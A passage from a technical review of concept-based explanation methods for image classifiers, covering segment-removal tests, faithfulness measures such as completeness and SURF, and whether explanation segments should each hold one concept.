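| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.12 |

SAM's segments did much better when the program hid them, but Watershed was slightly ahead when it showed only the explanation. SAM's explanations were also the largest, and hiding more of a picture makes a change of prediction more likely. A superpixel explanation may cover part of a dog and leave enough visible for the classifier to recognize it, while a SAM segment hides the whole dog. On ResNet-101 the advantage was smaller, with 56 changed predictions for SAM against 40 for SLIC, and SAM's explanations were again the largest.

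A third test, incremental deletion, removes segments one by one and adds up the model's confidence until the prediction changes, so lower is better. With standard LIME, SAM scored 1.12, worse than Watershed's 0.79 and SLIC's 0.81. With three modified versions of LIME, SAM scored between 0.44 and 0.50, better than any superpixel algorithm. This suggests that the order in which LIME ranks the segments strongly affects the score, even when the segments are the same. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that filling hidden areas with a fixed value can bias the preservation and deletion tests, and suggest a generative model as a remedy.

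Knab and colleagues' test on a second classifier is the most relevant to whether a segment reveals anything about a particular model. They took the explanations of EfficientNetB4 and hid the same segments from EfficientNetB3. Hiding SAM's segments changed EfficientNetB3's prediction on 69 of the 100 pictures, compared with 39 to 49 for the superpixels. Knab and colleagues count this as a strength because the explanation transfers. But if a segment contains the whole dog, hiding it should change the prediction of any competent dog classifier. The result confirms that the dog matters but doesn't show what distinguishes EfficientNetB4 from other classifiers.

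### OCCAM's removals

Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM on 15,380 Broden pictures, removing each method's concepts in the same way. For ResNet50, removing one concept lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 47.2% with OCCAM and 44.2% with CE-FAM. Removing the most influential concept in each picture lowered it by 93.9% with OCCAM and 84.1% with CE-FAM. Results for two other classifiers were similar, with OCCAM about 3 points ahead on the average drop and 8 to 10 points ahead on the largest drop.

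These drops also depend on how much of the picture the mask covers. Russo and colleagues excluded only masks that covered 99% or more of the picture, so the most influential concept could still be the whole object, such as "parrot" in a picture of a macaw.

In another experiment, on classifiers that match pictures to text, Russo and colleagues corrected for size by ranking concepts by importance relative to area. They removed each classifier's top three concepts from the pictures, starting with the least influential of the three. The accuracy of the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP fell from 69% to 23% after one removal, 11% after two and 7% after three. SigLIP's accuracy fell from 78% to 29%, 17% and 14%. Russo and colleagues suggest that SigLIP spreads its reliance over more evidence. It does keep about 18% of its original accuracy after three removals, compared with 10% for CLIP, although both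 lose most of their accuracy with the first.

The experiment does not compare removing these segments with removing other regions of the same size. The monotonic fall shows that the classifiers used something in the removed regions, but removing any three large pieces of an object might produce a similar fall. This baseline would need only the masks and the inpainting model that OCCAM already uses.

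### How much of the prediction the concepts cover

Removal tests check whether high-ranked concepts matter, but leave open how much of the classifier's behaviour the listed concepts miss. Yeh and colleagues call this property completeness. They measure it by allowing the classifier only the concept scores:

1. For each part of a picture, the program measures how closely its activations match each concept's direction, and sets weak matches to zero.
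2. A small trained network, with 500 units in its middle layer, converts these scores back into activations.
3. The rest of the original classifier makes its prediction from the converted activations.

The completeness score compares the resulting accuracy with the original one, after subtracting the accuracy of guessing from both:

η = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

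Suppose a classifier for 50 animals is right 90% of the time, and 72% of the time when it has only the concept scores. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time, so η is (72 − 2)/(90 − 2), or about 0.8.

Yeh and colleagues then divide completeness among the concepts with Shapley values, using η in place of the class probability, and call the result ConceptSHAP. ConceptSHAP handles the XOR example, where knowing only one of the two concepts is no better than guessing and knowing both is enough. The pair has a completeness of 1, and each concept gets half of it.

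HU-MCD needs no extra network, because it works at the last hidden layer, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations. The program splits the activation list h into a part for each concept and a remainder that no concept covers. If w is the list of weights for the class, then

w · h = w · h₁ + w · h₂ + … + w · h_remainder

Suppose w is (2, 1, 3) and h is (4, 2, 1), so the score is 13. If the "tyre" concept accounts for (4, 0, 0) of h and "logo" for (0, 2, 0), the tyre contributes 8 to the score, the logo 2 and the remainder 3. Splitting w instead of h in the same way gives each concept's share for the whole class. The coverage figures of 65% to 79% across HU-MCD's ten classes come from this second calculation.

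The contributions add up to the class score exactly, whereas Shapley estimates from samples only approximate it. But the sum would be exact even for randomly chosen directions, because the remainder absorbs whatever they miss. A good set of concepts leaves a small remainder, and nobody can show a reader what the remainder looks like. The method also needs a linear last step, which Grobrügge and colleagues name as a limitation. For earlier layers, they suggest approximating the rest of the network with a linear model.

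### Testing the faithfulness measures

Kumar and Ahuja noticed that nearly every new concept method came with its own measure of faithfulness, and that nobody had compared the measures. They argue that the resulting scores misled researchers into believing that current methods are faithful. Two of the measures, Yeh and colleagues' completeness and the one from ICE, are based on how well the concepts reproduce the model's predictions. ICE rebuilds the activations from the concepts and runs the last layer on them.

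Kumar and Ahuja object that a reader can't do either calculation, and that neither uses the importance scores shown to the reader, so those scores could be completely wrong without affecting the result. Both measures also ignore errors on classes other than the correct or predicted one. The divergence figures in *FACE* also compare rebuilt predictions with the originals, so they don't test importance scores either.

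Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, does only what a reader could do in principle. It multiplies the presence of each concept by its importance and adds up the products:

ŷ_i = Σ_k α_ik · P_ik

P_ik measures how strongly concept k of class i is present, α_ik is the concept's importance, and ŷ_i is the estimated score of class i. SURF makes this estimate for every class and compares all the estimates with the classifier's real outputs. One of its two error figures is the average absolute difference between the class scores. The other first converts the scores into probabilities:

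error = ½ Σ_i |p_i − p̂_i|

This is the share of the probability that ends up on the wrong classes, from 0 for a perfect explanation to 1.

To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja made explanations whose quality they knew. A perfect explanation gives each class one concept, the last layer's weights for that class. They first randomised the importance scores, then the directions too. A sound measure should give worse results at each step. They used a ResNet50 trained further on Caltech-101, which has 101 classes. The first three rows of the table show how often the stand-in chose the same top class as the classifier.

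| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importance | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness network | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE's reconstruction | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF, same top class | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF, probability on wrong classes | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

The completeness network gave random concepts much higher scores than perfect ones. Because it is trained, its result depends on how well training goes as well as on the concepts. Kumar and Ahuja trained a second version with a different objective, and it agreed with the classifier only about 6% of the time in all three settings. ICE's measure didn't change when the importance scores became random. SURF's probability error rose at both steps, but only slightly at the second because it was already close to its maximum.

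Kumar and Ahuja then evaluated seven existing methods with five concepts per class. One of them, CDISCO, finds its directions by a matrix factorisation called singular value decomposition.

| Method | Probability on wrong classes | Same top class |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
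| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. For MCD and HU-MCD, they left out the remainder because a reader can't interpret it. Without it, HU-MCD puts 38% of the probability on the wrong classes, although its full decomposition is exact. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts. With more concepts, MCD was more faithful, whereas HU-MCD's own deletion test had put HU-MCD ahead. The results also depend on the classifier. On another network, VGG11, the sparse autoencoder's error rose to 0.567 and MCD's to 0.738.

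SURF is a strict test because it applies each class's concepts to pictures of every other class. For example, CRAFT learns its "zebra" concepts from pictures that the classifier calls zebras, but SURF uses them to estimate how zebra-like a police van is. Kumar and Ahuja name this mismatch as one reason for the large errors. The test is fair for an explanation of the whole classifier, but someone who wants to know why the classifier called one picture a zebra may not need an explanation that passes it.

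SURF also treats importance scores as multipliers. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja calculated importance from the last layer's weights, which suits SURF's formula. CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which are shares of variance. They are never negative and are usually far too small to produce a class score. If every estimated class score is too small, the probabilities are nearly equal across classes, and the error is about 0.88 for a confident classifier even when the right class ranks first. CRAFT's results, an error of 0.878 with 90.6% agreement, are consistent with this. SURF's error was almost as high in the test with perfect directions and random importance. CRAFT's directions may therefore be better than its error suggests, but its importance scores can't be combined into a prediction.

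The benchmark doesn't show how faithful ACE is, because Kumar and Ahuja did not include it. SURF also currently works only at the final layer, while ACE takes its concepts from an earlier one. Because SURF measures only faithfulness, they recommend reporting it together with a test of how well people understand the concepts.

### Shapes that people recognised and the model didn't need

Researchers rarely know which features a classifier should rely on, but Yeh and colleagues built a dataset for which they knew. Each picture contained up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours, and only five of these kinds determined the labels. A network learned the labels with 99.9% accuracy, so it almost certainly used those five. The researchers then used each concept method to find five concepts. For each method, eight people looked at the ten closest examples of each concept and chose the shape those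 examples had in common.

| Method | Answers that matched the most common answer (out of 5) | Correct shapes found (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| ACE with superpixels | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| ACE with square patches | 4.63 | 3.00 |
| k-means | 4.75 | 3.75 |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.00 | 5.00 |

People agreed almost perfectly on what ACE's superpixel concepts showed, but the concepts led them to identify fewer than three of the five shapes that the network used. The other concepts showed irrelevant shapes or repeated one that ACE had already found. All four methods produced meaningful concepts by the standard of agreement, and agreement did not indicate which method had found what the network used.

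The shapes were simple, the samples were small, and Yeh and colleagues were testing their own method. Photographs also offer more opportunities for the same error, since they contain many more recognisable things that a classifier may ignore. A meaningful segment makes the result of a test on the classifier easier to state, since readers learn more from "hiding the logo changed the answer" than from a list of pixels. The strength of the result depends on how the program hid the logo, how large the segment was, and what else the segment contained, not on whether the segment is meaningful.

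## Whether each segment should hold exactly one concept

The main argument for requiring one concept per segment is that it makes explanations easier to interpret. An explanation usually attaches one score to each segment, and often one name. If a segment shows only a police logo, both are easy to interpret. If it shows a logo and a ladder, the score applies to the two together, and the name will probably fit only one of them.

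### What a mixed segment hides

Suppose a classifier adds up evidence for "police van", with the logo contributing 0.5, the light bar 0.2, and a ladder strapped to the side −0.4. If a superpixel algorithm puts the logo and the ladder in the same segment, that segment scores 0.1 and ranks below the light bar, although the logo contributes two and a half times as much as the light bar. A reader who names the segment "logo" will conclude that logos hardly matter, and one who names it "ladder" will conclude that ladders count slightly toward the class when they count against it.

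A better scoring rule wouldn't help, because a program that always hides or reveals the whole segment measures only the joint effect of its contents. A removal score, a LIME weight and a Shapley value would therefore all be 0.1. The mixed segment also weakens a deletion test. Hiding segments in order of their scores lowers the total by 0.2 at the first step, whereas hiding the logo alone would have lowered it by 0.5.

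### One concept in two segments

Suppose the algorithm cuts a tyre in half, and the classifier gives "police van" a probability of 0.9 if either half is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Removing one half leaves the probability unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 0.8. Shapley values give each half 0.4, because whichever half appears first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing.

If a tyre is split into two segments, both satisfy the one-concept requirement, since each shows only tyre. The requirement rules out mixing concepts within a segment but not splitting a concept across segments, and splitting can make an essential concept look useless in a removal test or half as important in a Shapley ranking. Readers can't detect the split from the scores, because a logo and a light bar would get the same scores if either one were enough for the prediction. They have to recognise that the two segments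 show the same thing.

Outlining the whole tyre would restore the full 0.8, but a van seen from the side has two tyres, and no sensible outline would include both. The program has to hide all the segments of a concept together, as Ghorbani and colleagues did in their removal test, and that works only if the method has grouped them correctly. ACE treated three ocean surfaces as separate concepts, so removing one could leave the other two to support the prediction.

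*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) explains how a network can scatter one concept over several clusters. A classifier trained to separate tigers, lions, cows and zebras doesn't have to group the two striped animals together, so "striped" may occupy one cluster among the tigers and another among the zebras. The paper's method represents a concept as a region of activation space that can include both clusters. However, a person has to supply examples of the concept first, so the method can't be used to determine whether ACE's oceans are one concept or three.

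### Parts inside wholes

The requirement also assumes that one can count the concepts in a segment, but the count depends on how finely one divides them. Counting only the smallest units doesn't solve this, because some concepts, such as "striped", exist only at a coarser level.

There is evidence that networks represent concepts at several levels too. In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) started from concept embedding models, which are concept bottleneck models that describe each concept by a list of numbers as well as a probability. They trained sparse autoencoders on the lists for a broad concept, such as "contains vegetables", and recovered narrower ones, such as "contains onions" and "contains carrots", that were not in the training labels.

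They then built a model with two levels. It estimates the probability of the broad concept as

p = ½ (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

where p⁺ is the probability of the likeliest narrower concept that occurs only when the broad one is present, and p⁻ is the same for those that occur only when it is absent. If onions get 0.9, carrots 0.2, and the likeliest sign of a dish without vegetables 0.3, then "contains vegetables" gets ½ (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.8. Onions and vegetables can both be present without competing for the same place in the explanation.

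ACE's three resolutions and DSEG-LIME's tree of wholes and parts apply the same idea to segments. They make the requirement workable by applying it one level at a time, so a wheel counts as one concept among the van's parts even though it has parts of its own. But segments from different levels overlap. The van's score already includes the wheel's, so a reader can't add the scores up or treat them as separate findings.

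### Several properties of the same pixels

Levels don't help with colour, texture and shape, because no outline separates the colour of a wing from its pattern. The problem is common in CUB, a collection of about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species often used to test concept-based models. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) matched 89 of the 112 concepts usually used with CUB to 12 body parts, an average of more than seven per part. A single bird won't have all the concepts for a part, but even a perfect outline of its wing will normally contain several.

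In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model has to treat such properties as one. They trained a model that compares each location in a picture with a direction for every concept. In one version, all concepts shared a single description of the location, which could match both the colour and the pattern of a wing only if the two concepts had almost the same direction. In the other version, each concept had its own description of the location.

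Separate descriptions raised concept accuracy from 77.2% to 90.4% in a network that sees only small patches, and from 82.5% to 95.8% in a ResNet50. The result depends partly on the scoring rule, which compares only the direction of a description and ignores its length. It also concerns the inside of a model, not the segments of an explanation, but it suggests that allowing only one concept per place lowers accuracy considerably.

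Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose that DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, represents an image patch as a mixture of concepts, for example rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. Their sparse autoencoder used about eight concepts per patch and reproduced over 88% of the variation in the activations. They set the number eight themselves, so it doesn't show how many concepts a patch holds.

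A natural alternative is to let concepts overlap and give each segment a list of concepts. Wittenmayer and colleagues do this for the largest segment in a scene, with a bar for each contributing concept and a separate map of where it is active. *CRAFT* describes a crop as a weighted sum of concepts, and Eisenberg and colleagues score each segment on every concept in their vocabulary. In the example of the logo and the ladder, a list would show the reader +0.5 and −0.4 instead of +0.1, without redrawing the segment. However, Eisenberg and colleagues build their explanations only from segments with positive contributions, so a segment in which the ladder outweighed the logo would not appear.

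Lists of concepts are harder to check than single scores. Masking pixels can hide a logo and leave the ladder visible, but it can't hide a wing's colour without also hiding its pattern. Removing only the colour requires changing the model's activations or repainting the wing, and either change may affect other concepts. Separating concepts by location can also fail when they occupy different pixels. Elisha and colleagues warn that in vision transformers, where every patch can exchange information with every other, current methods can't map "yellow beak" and "black eye" separately without each map spilling into the other.

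### Concepts without a region

Some concepts don't belong to any one part of an image. A segment that shows only the bill can't convey the CUB concept "bill shorter than the head". A count such as "two wheels" depends on both wheels, and an arrangement depends on the spaces between objects as well as the objects themselves. Aysel and colleagues had to leave 23 concepts, including overall size and shape, out of their location test because those concepts had no corresponding body part. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only concepts present as groups of pixels.

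*ConceptSeg-R1* (2026), which presents a segmentation method, distinguishes concepts that a viewer can identify from appearance alone from those that depend on context or further reasoning. This distinction matters because the meaningfulness requirement includes the condition that an example make sense on its own. A tyre meets this condition, but a spare tyre may not, because it can look exactly like any other tyre when shown without the back door it is mounted on.

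Networks also have concepts that aren't confined to one part of an image. DINOv2 has a few extra slots, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch of the image. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of concepts that were active only in these registers, including ones for lighting, motion blur and lens effects. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) gives examples of concepts spread over distant patches, which it labels "Despair" and "Yawning animal".

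Treating the whole picture as one segment would include these concepts, but also everything else in the picture. How much an explanation loses by leaving out arrangement, for example, depends on the class, as Ghorbani and colleagues showed with stitched pictures.

### Whether concepts sit where explanations put them

Even a concept with an obvious region may get its score from another part of the image. Aysel and colleagues tested this on post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which use a trained network to learn a direction for each concept from roughly 100 photographs with the concept and 100 without it. The models then predict a bird's species from how strongly each concept is present. A concept's contribution is its strength multiplied by its weight for the species.

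The concept with the largest contribution was present in only 55% of the photographs that the model classified correctly, and in 49% of all test photographs. For an American redstart with a plainly black throat, the top concept was "white throat". Poor labels can't fully account for this, because the concept with the greatest strength, before weighting, was present in 85% of the correctly classified photographs. Strengths and weights can both be negative, so another possible cause is that the absence of a white throat counted in favour of a species. Even then, an explanation that lists "white throat" would mislead, and an absence is another thing that has no region in the photograph.

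Aysel and colleagues also checked whether the most active area for the top concept contained the centre of the matching body part. The last column below gives the rate for an area of the same size placed at random.

| Area checked | Contained the part's centre | Random area |
|---|---|---|
| One twelfth of the picture | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| One quarter | 33.4% | 25% |
| One half | 59.0% | 50% |

The maps did slightly better than chance. A fairer baseline would probably be higher, since photographers tend to put the bird near the middle. The maps missed the right half of the picture 41% of the time. Their coarseness hardly explains that, though it could explain a near miss with the smallest area.

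Masking tests can check which parts of a picture a model uses without relying on heatmaps. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out either the body part a concept refers to or an unrelated part. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the concept's score changed by an average of 0.113 when the relevant part was hidden and 0.107 when an unrelated part was hidden. With the tail hidden, the model still predicted the tail's colour, which it could infer from the head or body. The same kind of model did much better on artificial pictures in which the shape in one place gave no clue to the shape in another, with changes of 0.500 and 0.052. The model seems to use unrelated parts largely because, in its training pictures, they give clues to the concept.

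The way images are labelled may encourage models to predict a concept from regions outside the part it names. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that saliency maps for the wing concept highlighted the whole bird and those for leg colour did not highlight the leg, although it cautions that saliency maps may suit such models badly. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues that such findings come from labels that are identical for every photograph of a species. If "grey leg" applies even when the legs are out of view, training encourages a model to recognise the species first and infer the leg colour from it.

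Saralajew and colleagues tested the objection by training the same model on species-wide labels and on labels made for each photograph. The two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of picture-concept pairs. They counted a hit when a concept's strongest patch lay close to the right part of the bird. With species-wide labels, 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts were hits, because the model relied on the head to predict concepts for other parts. With labels made for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%. Tail and leg concepts still reached only 8% and 4%, so better labels solve at most part of the problem.

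In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found that for classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts was active almost everywhere except on the animal. When they hid the animal, the concept disappeared. They call these "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as meaning that the object is in the image but not at that location. A heatmap would suggest that the classifier relies on the background, and a segment cut from the active area might show only grass. The segment would then hold exactly one concept, but not the one that was active there.

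These results concern explanations that first compute a concept's strength from the whole image and then locate the concept. ACE is less affected because it runs each segment through the classifier alone on a grey background, so the head can't contribute to the tail's activations. However, a classifier may respond to an isolated tail quite differently from how it uses the tail in a photograph.

### Whether importance should choose the segments

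A stricter version of the requirement is that each segment's one concept also be important to the model. Ghorbani and colleagues list importance among the properties of a good explanation, which is a reason to apply it as early as possible and discard unimportant segments, as Posada-Moreno and colleagues' SPACE does. Choosing segments only for their clarity, without testing their importance to the classifier, risks a clear explanation of concepts it doesn't use.

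Selecting segments by importance hides negative findings from readers, such as the unimportance of asphalt for "police van". If a method drops unimportant segments at the start, readers can't tell whether the classifier ignores asphalt or nobody checked.

The other drawback is that the method loses an independent check. Suppose a program covers each of 100 segments in grey, keeps the ten that lower the classifier's score most, and then reports that covering those ten lowers the score. That result is nearly guaranteed. Some of the ten will have been chosen because the grey patch itself lowered the score, and it will do so again. Testing on new photographs, with another way of hiding segments, would restore much of the check.

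Methods differ in when they bring importance in:

| When importance enters | Methods | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before grouping the segments | SPACE, CX-ToM | Less clutter, but ignored concepts never appear |
| While forming the concepts | FACE | Concepts fit the predictions, but may be hard to name |
| After forming the concepts | ACE, CRAFT, HU-MCD, ConceptScope | Ignored concepts can appear with a low score |

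*CRAFT* is in the last group but still favours the concepts the model uses. It warns that the classifier may not use the concepts that make sense to people, and its stated aim is to understand the model, not how people labelled the data.

ConceptScope makes the most use of unimportant concepts. For each class, Choi and Lim measure how necessary and how sufficient a concept c is, averaging two ratios over the pictures:

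N = confidence in the full picture / confidence with c hidden

S = confidence with only c visible / confidence in the full picture

A concept's alignment score is the mean of N and S. Suppose the confidence for "police van" is 0.8, falls to 0.4 when the tyre is hidden, and is 0.4 with the tyre alone. The tyre then has N = 2, S = 0.5 and a score of 1.25. If hiding the asphalt changes nothing and asphalt alone gives 0.08, it has N = 1, S = 0.1 and a score of 0.55. Concepts that score well above the class average become "target" concepts. The rest stay in the results as "context", and Choi and Lim call a context concept a "bias" if it is unusually strong in the class. Asphalt would probably be labelled a bias, but that label describes the picture collection and doesn't show that a classifier relies on asphalt.

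Keeping bias concepts proved useful. Choi and Lim divided ImageNet's test pictures by whether the target and bias concepts were strong or weak, and ran 34 trained classifiers on them. Accuracy was highest where both were strong and lowest where both were weak. Whether the target concepts were strong or weak, the classifiers did better when the bias concepts were strong. This doesn't prove that the classifiers rely on bias concepts, because pictures with a typical background may be easier for other reasons too, but a method that kept only target concepts could not have found the pattern.

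Akash and colleagues take a middle position with LAD, which fixes the concept names first and then uses the classifier's activations to determine what each name stands for. They compared it with FACE on insertion and deletion tests, using 500 ImageNet classes and 25 concepts per class. Higher scores are better on both tests. LAD did better than FACE on insertion (0.973 against 0.952) but worse on deletion (0.902 against 0.939). They attribute the deletion gap to FACE being able to use any direction that affects the decision, including ones that people can't interpret, and they accept the lower score in exchange for named concepts.

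The named phrases improved the method's deletion score, which fell from 0.902 to 0.507 when Akash and colleagues let the factorisation learn its own weights instead of taking them from the phrases. On photographs of the retina, where signs of disease are small and local, LAD also beat FACE on deletion, by 0.954 to 0.863. But the percentage that LAD prints beside each name is the concept's share of the reconstructed activations, not of the prediction, so a large share doesn't show that the classifier needs the concept. Doubling the phrases per class to 50 raised LAD's deletion score on ImageNet to 0.953, above FACE's score with 25, but it also gave readers more concepts to go through.
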